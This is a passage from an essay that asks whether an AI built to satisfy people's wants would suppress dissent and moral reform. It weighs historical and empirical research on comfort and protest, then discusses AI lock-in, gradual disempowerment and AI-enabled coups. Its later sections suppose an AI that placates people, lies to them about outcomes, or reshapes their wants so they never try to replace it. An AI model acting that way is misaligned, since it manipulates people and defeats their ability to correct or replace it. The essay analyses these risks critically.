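The people whom states sterilised had almost none of these. Many were in institutions, and officials didn't always tell them what the operation was. Convicts in Oklahoma did raise money for a legal challenge, and in 1942 the Supreme Court struck down that state's law for sterilising repeat offenders. But it left *Buck v. Bell* in place. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a law that resembled Laughlin's model, and revulsion at the regime discredited eugenics more than any American campaign had. Even so, Virginia did not repeal its sterilisation law until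 1974.

In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had marked an X on a form she believed was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, and the case led to federal rules on consent. Chesterton had made the moral argument half a century earlier, but winning this protection took people who had suffered the harm and lawyers who were on their side.

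Dissent helped to correct both mistakes, much faster where the dissenters had leverage. It shows that somebody objects to a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the objection is right. A society needs facts and argument to tell a justified objection, like Carrie Buck's, from a mistaken one, like Harry Laughlin's. But a society that kept both of them quiet in 1927 would have left the sterilisation law in place.

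## Whether comfort quiets dissent

According to step 3 of the argument about AI, people whose wants are satisfied will mostly stop objecting. Frederick Douglass thought the holidays slaveholders gave enslaved people had this effect, but he couldn't test it. Researchers have since compared people who got a comfort with similar people who didn't, to see how content or rebellious each group was. The results conflict, partly because "comfort" covers very different things, from a television serial to a secure income.

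### Television and the internet under dictatorship

By the 1980s most East Germans regularly watched West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) found that this increased support for the communist regime. Western scholars had assumed that it weakened the regime, since the broadcasts carried uncensored news and showed how much richer the West was.

Kern and Hainmueller used geography to estimate the effect of West German television. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. The signal didn't reach most of the Dresden district, where 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts surveyed. If Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest of the country, any difference in attitudes probably came from television. The researchers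 checked its housing, pollution, crime, divorce rate and votes in the 1946 elections, and found no sign that it was fundamentally different. Hardly anyone could have moved for better reception either, since East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime.

The data on attitudes come from a secret government survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" on a four-point scale. After allowing for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that West German television raised support for the regime by about 0.2 to 0.26 points, or up to about a quarter of the way from "largely disagree" to "largely agree".

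The most likely reason is that people watched television for fun. It raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller also considered whether news about crime and unemployment had made the West less appealing to viewers, but found weaker evidence for this.

People's behaviour fits the survey. East Germans who applied to emigrate risked losing their jobs. In the Dresden district, counties without West German television had about 6 applications a year per 1,000 residents, against 2.8 in counties with at least some reception. Residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish. When the authorities ordered them to remove it, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. Officials who wanted to keep the dish had a reason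 to exaggerate, but reports like this one persuaded the leadership, which largely legalised private dishes in August 1988.

This looks like placation, because West German television didn't ease the shortages or open the Berlin Wall. But the effect was modest, and other things mattered too. East Berlin had good reception but the second-highest rate of emigration applications among the eight districts. In the survey, 78% of respondents said they felt closely attached to East Germany, and within a year huge crowds were demonstrating against its government. The best-known demonstrations were in Leipzig, where people could watch West German television.

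The broadcasts don't seem to have caused the revolution either. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern answered "no" in a later article. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, also found no evidence that television was important in mobilising the protesters. So entertainment made young people somewhat more content with the regime while it looked permanent, but didn't stop them from protesting once they had a chance to change it.

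Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports an experiment on a related question, whether people want forbidden information at all. Its subtitle, "1984 or Brave New World?", refers to George Orwell's novel about a dictatorship that hides the truth and Aldous Huxley's about one where people are too well entertained to look for it. Chen and Yang gave some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* puts the number of students at 1,800, while a Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives 1,400.

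Free access alone did not lead the students to look up politically sensitive news. For four months, another group also got quizzes that paid about $2.50 and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, these students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on foreign news sites than the access-only group after the quizzes stopped. When the free access ended, 23% of the newly exposed students paid for it themselves.

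Their opinions changed as well. Lantern reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. Students became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad. These are changes in attitudes and plans, and leaving China to study is different from trying to reform it.

The experiment didn't vary the students' comfort, so it can't show that comfort kept them from looking for uncensored news. It is relevant because they had little desire for that news, though many of them valued it once they had tried it. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association. The students' lack of interest resembles an adaptive preference, though removing the barrier alone didn't change it. A system that gave uncensored news to everyone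 who asked would have satisfied the access-only group and left their views as they were. News didn't spread much between students, and Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of people gained free access.

### Oil money and political quiet

Several oil-rich Gulf monarchies give their citizens government jobs, cheap fuel and free health care, and collect little or no income tax. Political scientists call them rentier states because they get more of their income from a resource than from taxes. The theory is that citizens who pay no tax and receive generous benefits have less reason to demand a say in government.

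The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he says that oil states in the developing world are about 50% more likely than other developing countries to have autocratic rulers. But in the 2001 paper he found some support for three explanations, and only one is that governments buy people off. Oil also pays for soldiers and police, and it can make a country rich without moving its people into the kinds of work and education that usually accompany demands for democracy.

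Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo questioned whether oil has this effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark is a poor way to judge what oil did. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as its oil income grew. In general, countries did not, and some results suggested they became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and could spend the profits themselves, so a study that averages over two centuries would miss it. Their reply is plausible, but it leaves a much shorter period of evidence for the theory.

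The Arab uprisings of 2011 show how hard it is to separate the effects of spending from those of force. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and few people joined the protest that activists had planned for March. But the government had also banned demonstrations and filled the streets with police. Bahrain promised each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, a few days before protests were due. Huge crowds turned out anyway, many of them from the Shia majority, who complained of discrimination and wanted an elected government. The monarchy put the uprising down with help from Saudi troops. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which were worth more than Bahrain's, and free basic food for over a year. That November, protesters angry about corruption forced their way into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned later that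 month.

The Gulf also shows that a bargain of this kind can leave out most of a country's residents. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are about a tenth of the population. Most of the rest are migrant workers, many of whom could for years not change jobs without their employer's permission. Comfortable citizens did not build a movement on their behalf like the one Manchester's manufacturers joined. Much of the pressure on Qatar to change its rules came from foreign unions and journalists before the 2022 World Cup. The law may explain the lack of a citizens' movement better than comfort does, since neither state lets people campaign as freely as Britain did in 1788.

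### Friendly contact with the powerful

Martin Luther King Jr. feared a peace without justice, and some psychologists have asked whether friendly relations between unequal groups produce such a peace. In an experiment reported in *The Irony of Harmony* (Saguy, Tausch and colleagues, 2009), people joined a group with power or a group without it, and the two groups met to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. The powerful group then divided extra course credits between the two groups. Members of the weaker group expected a fairer division after discussing what they had in common than after discussing differences. The powerful group was less generous than they had hoped.

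The second study surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. *National Identification Counteracts the Sedative Effect of Positive Intergroup Contact* summarizes later work with similar results among black South Africans and among black and Latino students in the United States.

The quieting effect of intergroup contact looks much weaker when studies are combined. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, contact had a correlation of −0.07 with seeing injustice and −0.06 with taking or planning collective action, and the second figure could easily be zero. Correlations this small account for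 less than 1% of the variation between people. Reimer and Sengupta also predicted that 36% of studies would find that people with more contact were more likely to act. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* notes that the quieting effect did not replicate among disadvantaged groups in some settings.

Nearly all of these studies measured contact and attitudes only once, so the causation could be backwards. For example, activists may avoid making friends in the group they are campaigning against. A few experiments found that friendly contact made people more willing to act when the member of the powerful group admitted that the inequality was unjust.

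People who have more good experiences with a powerful group tend to have fewer bad ones. Reimer and Sengupta's most useful finding is that, after controlling for bad experiences, good ones no longer had any clear relationship with collective action, while bad ones were still associated with more of it. So pleasant contact may not itself discourage people from acting, and the earlier results may have arisen because people with more pleasant contact had fewer bad experiences.

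This is good news for school exchange programmes, but less so for the argument about AI. If bad treatment is what gets people to act, an AI system that shielded them from rude officials and hostile neighbours could make them less likely to act without adding any pleasures, even if the rules that disadvantaged them stayed the same.

### Why secure people often protest

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, argued that protest was becoming more common in the richest and safest societies, the opposite of what we would expect if comfort generally quieted people. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he proposed that people give priority to whatever was scarce while they were growing up. Europeans who had lived through war and depression wanted order and stable prices, while their children took these for granted and cared more about free speech and having a say. In surveys from six Western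 European countries around 1970, people over 65 who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and having a say first by more than ten to one. Among the youngest adults, the two groups were about equal.

Inglehart and Christian Welzel extended this into a general theory in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), using surveys from about 80 societies. They argue that economic security leads people to value self-expression, which includes tolerance, equality for women and political freedom, and that people with these values push for democracy and make it work. This is a version of the explanation from rising security, but it holds that security makes people more demanding as well as kinder. The theory implies that once people have enough to eat, they will tend to start demanding other things from their government, such as elections.

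Part of the evidence is circular. The measure of self-expression values includes whether a person has signed a petition or might do so, so it can't independently show that people with these values protest more. The measure also includes how happy people say they are, because countries where more people report being happy also tend to have more people who have signed a petition or might. That pattern is some evidence against the view that only unhappy people complain.

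Other critics doubt the first surveys. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt (1991) pointed out that the standard question listed "fighting rising prices" as a priority but had no option about jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, people with economic worries had no suitable option, and some chose "giving people more say" instead, which made them look less materialistic than they were.

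The link from values to democracy is also weaker than the theory needs. In *Democracy by Demand?* (2017), Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen found no clear evidence that self-expression values make countries more democratic, after allowing for the possibility that democracy produces those values. People who have always been able to criticise the government may come to value that freedom. It still seems likely that secure people want more freedom, but it is much less certain that this desire leads to their getting it.

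Alexis de Tocqueville gave an older reason to expect unrest when conditions improve. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he observed that France had been growing richer for decades before 1789, and that the Revolution had its main support around Paris, where the old restrictions had loosened most. He thought people put up with a wrong while it seems inevitable and find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it, much as Douglass had said of himself.

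France is a poor test, because a bad harvest in 1788 had also made bread very expensive by the following summer. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), by Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen, uses better data from Russia, which freed its privately owned serfs in 1861. Peasants on state land had a different status and different reforms. Unrest rose sharply among the former serfs compared with the state peasants. Tocqueville would have predicted this, but the terms of emancipation were also bad. Landowners often kept the best land, and the peasants had to pay for the rest over decades. The reform raised hopes and then disappointed them, so the case doesn't show what a generous reform would have done.

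A third line of research starts from the fact that most people with grievances never organise. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that there is nearly always enough discontent to support a movement, and that whether one appears depends on money, time, skills and existing organisations. They paid particular attention to "conscience constituents", who support a cause without expecting to benefit from it. The Manchester petitioners fit this description, as do the well-fed people who campaigned for the welfare of hens.

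The students who volunteered to register black voters in Mississippi in the summer of 1964 mostly came from comfortable families, and had to support themselves and bring money for bail. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared 720 people who went with 239 who applied, were accepted and then withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause, so the discontent that led them to apply doesn't explain why only some of them went. Those who went belonged to more organisations, especially political ones, and had closer ties to other volunteers.

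Severe hardship can also make people quieter. In 1931, researchers went to Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had more free time than ever, yet library loans had fallen by about half, even though borrowing had become free. The workers had been active and organised before the closure, but now political clubs lost members and fewer people read the socialist newspaper. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who wrote up the study, had expected to learn whether unemployment led to revolt, and found mostly resignation. So neither free time nor misery is enough to produce dissent.

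### Whether the giver can take it back

Some of the conflict between these findings may come from who controls the comfort. A Manchester manufacturer could offend the government and keep his factory, whereas a Saudi civil servant could lose his job and a dish owner in Weissenberg could lose the dish. Comfort should make dissent less risky when it comes from people's own property or education, and riskier when it depends on the goodwill of the powerful, even for someone who feels no gratitude. Freed slaves seem to have understood this when they asked for land and not only wages.

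The closest tests come from anti-poverty programmes. In northern Uganda, the government invited groups of young people to apply for grants to start skilled trades, and chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random. Members of the chosen groups each received a single payment of nearly $400, and four years later they were earning considerably more than members of the other groups. In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018), Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found that the recipients became more likely to join, campaign for and vote for the opposition. Blattman and his colleagues suggest that people who could support themselves no longer needed favours from the ruling party and felt free to say what they thought.

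A trial in the dry north-east of Brazil supports the same conclusion. Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues arranged for randomly chosen households to get rainwater tanks, and reported the results in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022). People with tanks asked politicians for fewer personal favours and were less likely to vote for the incumbent mayor.

The result was different in Uruguay, where from 2005 the government gave poor households a different kind of help, a monthly payment that it could have stopped. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito, 2011) compared households just poor enough to qualify with those that narrowly missed out. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

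This is the contrast one would expect if people who depend on the government are less willing to oppose it. But Uganda, Brazil and Uruguay differ in many other ways, and voters may have liked Uruguay's programme better. All three countries also held elections, and voting for the opposition is a mild form of dissent. None of the studies here tested the idea directly. A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same benefit, but one group would own it outright and the government could take it away from the other. It would then compare how many people in each group signed petitions or joined protests.

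Psychologists have compared the two kinds of help more directly, though they measured people's willingness to receive help rather than its effect on dissent. They distinguish solving a problem for someone from giving the person the means to solve it. In *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, Nadler and Halabi reported experiments with artificial groups and with Israeli Arabs and Jews. They proposed that people who identify strongly with a low-status group will not want a high-status group to solve their problems for them if the ranking between the groups seems open to change, and their results supported this. Such people may feel that taking this help means accepting the ranking.

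*Defensive Helping* (2009) studied the people who give help. Members of a high-status group who thought their position was insecure protected it by offering help that kept the other group dependent. When reminded of an identity that both groups shared, they instead offered help that built independence. The Gulf governments' sudden generosity in 2011 looks a lot like help given out of insecurity. These experiments show which kind of help people want to give or receive, but not whether people who accept help that keeps them dependent become less likely to protest, which is the question that matters most for step 3.

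### From a little comfort to complete satisfaction

The comforts in these studies all left most of people's wants unsatisfied. East Germans with good reception still queued for scarce goods and could not visit Hamburg. Grant recipients in Uganda were still poor by almost any standard, and Kuwaitis with free food still had a prime minister they considered corrupt. Applying these results to an AI that satisfied every want would mean extrapolating far beyond the range of the data.

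Extending these findings to AI could understate or overstate how much comfort quiets dissent. Television had a small effect, but a system that also provided company, status and interesting work might have a much larger one. On the other hand, where people stayed quiet partly out of fear, as many did in Saudi Arabia, the effect of comfort looks larger than it was. And if Inglehart is right that people develop new wants once their old ones are satisfied, the system would have to deal with demands that nobody was making when it started.

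It also matters when researchers measure the effect. Chen and Yang followed students for a year and a half, and the effect of West German television on East Germans could no longer be observed as soon as politics changed. Inglehart's theory is about what happens when a generation grows up secure, which takes decades. A population might be grateful at first and grow demanding later, or the reverse, and short experiments would give the wrong answer either way.

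If people had no unsatisfied wants of any kind, step 3 would be true almost by definition, because they would have nothing to protest about. But the people in these studies who protested despite their comforts usually wanted something other than more comfort. In Bahrain they wanted an elected government, while the king and his supporters wanted to keep the existing one, so no payment to each family could have satisfied both sides.

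## What a want-satisfying AI would take away

Somebody was dissatisfied before each of the changes in this table, but the discontented groups differed greatly in what they could do about it.

| Case | Who was discontented | Did the people harmed take part? | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | Quakers, provincial petitioners, a few former slaves | Very few in Britain | Petitions and a sugar boycott | Ban in 1807 |
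| Slavery | Enslaved people and abolitionists | Yes | Labour, arson, arms, flight to an enemy army | Emancipation in stages from 1793 |
| Votes for women | A minority of women | Yes, though most stayed silent | Little until parties wanted women's votes | The vote, from 1893 in New Zealand |
| Civil rights | Most black Americans, some white allies | Yes | Boycotts, publicity, black votes in the North | Federal laws of 1964 and 1965 |
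| Animals | People with plenty to eat | No | Ballots and petitions | Cruelty laws and some cage bans, while slaughter rose |
| Prohibition | Protestant churches, wives of drinkers | Many wives did | A bloc of swing voters | National ban, then repeal in 1933 |
| Eugenics | Educated professionals | No, and the reform itself did the harm | Money, prestige, public office | At least 60,000 sterilisations |

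Every campaign, including the two that did harm, relied at least partly on people's wants about others. An AI that only looked after each person's own life would have left much of the discontent behind these campaigns in place. Leverage helps to explain who had to give way and when, but it had little to do with who was right. The Anti-Saloon League had more leverage than the suffragists had during most of their campaign.

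A want-satisfying AI could remove discontent, and the technology behind it could take away people's leverage, even if they stayed discontented. Either loss could happen without the other.

### Granting, placating and reshaping

A system built to keep people's wants satisfied could do so in at least three ways. One is to grant what people ask for. A system that did this might have freed Frederick Douglass the first time he asked. It could be a stronger force for moral change than any abolitionist, but only if somebody asked and nobody's opposing want outweighed the request. It would do nothing for people who had already stopped wanting more than their circumstances allowed.

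A second kind of system would placate people with comforts until the complaints stopped, as slaveholders tried to do with whisky at Christmas.

The third kind would reshape the wants themselves. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers what could happen after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any task a person can. He expects most beings in such a world to be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and thinks parents could probably choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would be much more likely to endorse it than to secretly hate it, which is what people usually imagine. In his view, somebody would have designed them to endorse it, so the dictator would have no need to spy on them.

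A system that only granted requests could still reshape wants, because people might ask it to. MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot might choose to make his faith unshakeable, and that ordinary people might come under social pressure to make permanent their loathing of whatever views their community found unacceptable. Parents might ask for children who would never reject the family's values. Each request concerns the person who makes it or their family, but enough of them could make the society's morality very hard to change.

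All three systems could also produce the same reports of satisfaction, so someone who saw only the reports could not tell whether a slave had been freed, had been given a more comfortable cabin or had come to want different things.

### A hundred people and one practice

In this invented example, the result depends heavily on which wants the system counts. Suppose 100 people live with a practice that subordinates 10 of them. Of those 10, 3 object and 7 have adapted and no longer mind either way. Another 5 people object on behalf of the 10, and the remaining 85 want to keep the practice. The system gives each objection a weight of 8 because the objectors care a great deal, and each supporter's want a weight of 1 because the supporters care only mildly. Assume for now that the supporters' wants are only about how the 10 should live.

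| What the system counts | Against the practice | For the practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wants | 8 × 8 = 64 | 85 | It stays |
| Only wants about one's own life | 3 × 8 = 24 | 0 | It ends |
| Only wants about one's own life, after comforts remove the three objections | 0 | 0 | Nothing counts against it |

When all wants count, the seven people who have adapted decide the result. If they had objected too, the total against the practice would have been 15 × 8 = 120, and the practice would have ended. Three of them would have been enough, because 11 × 8 = 88. Campaigns try to win over people like these three. A system that kept them comfortable might prevent them from ever reconsidering, and it would keep finding, accurately, that the practice had more support than opposition.

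The outcome also depends on the weights. If each objection had a weight of 11, the original eight objectors would have won 88 to 85. Probably no one could measure the strength of people's wants precisely enough to tell an 8 from an 11.

Counting only wants about one's own life seems fairer to the 10. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar restriction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), arguing that if preferences about other people count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much others respect or like him. In the example, the restriction excludes the wishes of 85 people who just prefer others to be subordinate.

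But the restriction also excludes the wants of the five outsiders, and would have excluded those of the Manchester petitioners. It protects the 10 only if their supposed superiors gain nothing from the practice, which was not true of slavery. If just 25 of the 85 made money from the practice, they would have a want about their own lives, and it would prevail by 25 to 24.

Comforts are a problem under either rule. Suppose that all 10 subordinated people objected, and the case for ending the practice won by 120 points to 85. Ending it would leave the people who favored the practice with 85 points of unsatisfied wants. If the system instead comforted the 10 until they stopped objecting, only the five outsiders who still cared about the practice would be unsatisfied, at 40 points. A system built to minimize dissatisfaction would choose the comforts, even though the objectors had the stronger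 claim by its own count.

Even if a want-satisfying AI is benevolent, somebody has to decide whose wants count, how much they count, and whether removing an objection is as good as addressing it. These are moral questions, and being able to satisfy wants doesn't answer them.

### Whether everyone can be satisfied

The five outsiders want the practice to end and the 85 want it to continue. If a want is satisfied only when the world is the way the person wants it to be, no outcome can satisfy all 90, however powerful the AI is. With enough resources, the AI can build a house for each of two people who want one, but it can't satisfy both a person who wants someone else to be free and a third person who wants him not to be. Some wants about one's own life conflict in the same way. The people Kant describes want to rank above their neighbours, and they can't all do so.

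The system could avoid some conflicts by separating people. A community that wanted strict religious laws could live under them, while its neighbours lived as they liked. But separation wouldn't satisfy people who object to what happens elsewhere, such as the Quakers in England who wanted slaves in Jamaica freed.

"Satisfied" can also mean feeling satisfied, and everyone could be satisfied in this sense. The system could tell the outsiders that the practice had ended and tell the 85 that it continued, but the outsiders would not get what they wanted if the system was lying to them. Or it could give the 85 convincing simulations of subordinates. The outsiders would then get what they wanted, and this might even be a good solution if the experience was all the 85 wanted and the simulations had no feelings.

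Strictly speaking, people with conflicting wants can't all be satisfied unless the system ignores some of those wants or changes them. This weakens step 3 of the argument about AI, because a system that left people's wants about others alone would still have opponents on one side or the other of every moral dispute, though they might not be able to achieve anything.

### Power without workers

The Confederacy depended on enslaved people's work, so they could weaken it by walking away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could slowly erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. They expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others, since those with economic power also influence politics and public opinion. The result could be effectively irreversible. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's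 authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators wanted.

Strikes would probably be among the first forms of dissent to lose their effect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that whoever seized power could replace striking or disobedient people with AI workers, which a planter in 1831 could not do. Boycotts might stay effective for longer, because businesses need customers as well as staff, as the merchants of Birmingham did. But boycotts work only while ordinary people's spending is a large part of business income.

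Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have another reason to care about them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI taxes to oil-rich rentier states. It proposes taxing AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The comparison is useful, but the paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf monarchies. Their citizens lack a way to make the government answer to them, and a tax on AI would not provide one. It might even make the state more dependent on AI for its income. People would get money, but they would depend on the government to keep providing it, as Saudi civil servants do for their jobs.

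Rulers have also needed soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* lists control of an autonomous army as one of three ways AI could make elites less dependent on everyone else, along with surveillance and automated production. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control weapons could leave any room for human disobedience. It suggests that countries might be wise to insist that even their enemies keep humans in control, since autonomous weapons might pursue military goals without compassion.

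Citizens would still have votes. A democratic state could tax AI companies or own shares in them and distribute the proceeds, and voters could remove a government that refused. This seems to give citizens some protection. Many of the people who signed petitions against the slave trade had neither votes nor any labour that Parliament needed, and the trade still ended. But a vote has force only if the losers accept the result, and they have accepted it partly because holding on to power against the public would hurt them. Kentucky's legislature took the school vote away from women in three cities in 1902 because it had little to fear from doing so.

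A different objection is that people will resist losing their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a slide towards disaster in which each change reinforces the next and almost nobody resists. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the resistance that AI has already provoked, including hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He expects people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced to form rival camps. Fear of what AI might become could then change its course before the feared technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

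History supports his view that people will resist, but it gives less support to the view that they will succeed. He admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed them. If people lose leverage as AI improves, resistance will be most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see.

Jedlička also relies on reactance, people's tendency to try to regain their freedom when they think somebody is threatening it. This applies well to an AI that takes someone's job or gives orders, but less well to one that gives people what they want, since they may not notice any threat. Jedlička notes that in the most extreme version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI systems neutralise or placate people, who end up in a position like that of "cattle in an industrial farm". His objection is weakest against this version,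 because placating people prevents the reaction he expects.

People living under a benevolent AI might still need leverage, because well-meaning authorities have often needed correcting. General Banks asked what Louisiana's freed people needed only after they had refused to work on his terms. A want-satisfying AI might ask first, and it could ask everyone every day, but if it asked the wrong question or ignored an answer, nobody could make it reconsider by refusing to work.

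The need for workers has also influenced which values survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, repeats their point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. Employers who needed literate workers, for example, had a reason to support schools whatever they thought of the poor. Without such reasons, people's welfare would depend more on what others believed they were owed, and those beliefs would have become harder to challenge.

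### Fewer shocks

Most of the successful campaigns also benefited from an upheaval that the campaigners had not caused. The American Revolution helped British abolitionists, the Civil War helped American slaves, the First World War helped British suffragists and the Cold War helped the civil rights movement.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider why governments have never managed to stay the same for long. They describe four causes, and argue that AGI could remove each of them:

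- Foreign powers intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. A world government, or something close to it, would have no foreign enemies.
- Leaders age and die, and their successors think differently. AI systems need not die, and medicine might stop people from ageing.
- New technology spreads new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This would end once a civilisation had invented everything important, and a dominant power with loyal AI systems might be safe from it much earlier.
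- People rebel. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which loyal machines would not do. Others succeed against a united government, but only when it is not much stronger than its people.

Some of these causes may have mattered less than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw richer and happier countries. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Western television made East Germans more content, though party members and teenagers may have responded to what they saw differently.

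"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. The institution could store its values in AI minds, keep many copies in different places, and check newer systems against the originals. The paper claims that this would be possible, not that it is likely. It assumes that people learn to build AI systems that reliably share a chosen goal, and that most of the world's powers agree to the arrangement or one of them dominates the rest.

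MacAskill, who builds on their work, thinks some lasting loss of openness is fairly likely this century. One of his reasons is that a government could extend its hold on power in stages. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it might use that time to develop the means of lasting another 20, and then another 40. He also expects advanced AI to predict and manage floods, epidemics and political mistakes, so fewer accidents would upset the existing order.

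A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if there were many such institutions with conflicting values. They might fight or compete, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. The full essay partly answers this by saying that rivals could coexist indefinitely without changing if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Nobody knows whether technology will favour defenders that much.

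A want-satisfying AI would try to prevent wars and epidemics because nearly everyone wants to avoid them, which is a more innocent reason than a dictator has for preventing upheaval. Preventing them would be an enormous good, and electoral reform would not justify another world war. Such shocks also do not reliably help reform, since the Terror and war with France set back the British campaign against the slave trade for a decade. But a society without them would need some other occasion to reconsider rules that most people found comfortable.

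Whether such a society would count as locked in depends on the definition. On one definition, which Finnveden and colleagues take from the philosopher Toby Ord, lock-in means that important features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. People who lived with a want-satisfying AI might not meet that definition, because they might be able to change their morality whenever they liked but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues prefer to define lock-in as the narrowing of a wide range of possible long-run outcomes to a much smaller one. On their definition, permanent contentment could lock in a society's values as firmly as force could. They acknowledge that a drawback of their definition is that it does not distinguish a society that hastily fixed its first guess from one that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

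The hardest case for a want-satisfying AI would be a population that came to want it gone. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to keep power, to obey some group of people, and not to interfere much with what those people believe. If a new technology led the people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. An AI that only granted requests would let itself be replaced. One that also aimed to keep everyone satisfied in future might foresee that people would be less satisfied without it, and so have a reason to reshape their wants so that they never wanted to replace it.

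### Removing the annoyance

A moral complaint usually irritates people long before it becomes a movement. *Why Moral Progress is Annoying* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) begins with a person trying to enjoy a bacon sandwich while somebody at the table talks about being vegan. He cares about animals and would act if a neighbour mistreated a dog, but he rolls his eyes. The two philosophers also cite a 1975 newspaper report in which employers told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and couldn't take a joke.

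Westra and Kelly attribute such reactions to "norm psychology", the mental machinery that lets people follow local rules without thinking about them. Even ordering a meal is tiring for a traveller abroad, because her habits no longer match the rules around her. People feel the same strain, which Westra and Kelly call "affective friction", when the rules change at home. Unfamiliarity causes this friction, so a good new rule can grate as much as a bad one. They conclude that people should not trust the "eyeroll heuristic", the assumption that it is fine to ignore anything preachy and annoying.

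Their essay argues from well-chosen examples and doesn't measure how often annoying demands turn out to be right; the campaigners for Prohibition were presumably annoying too. But if the explanation is roughly correct, a system that tried to spare people irritation would tend to work against new moral ideas when they were weakest, with few people holding them and many finding them tiresome. It could do this without banning anything, by seating the diners at different tables or softening a friend's message before it arrived. In Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, committed minorities had almost no effect until they reached about a quarter of the group, and a minority that rarely met anyone who disagreed with it would have trouble growing to that size.

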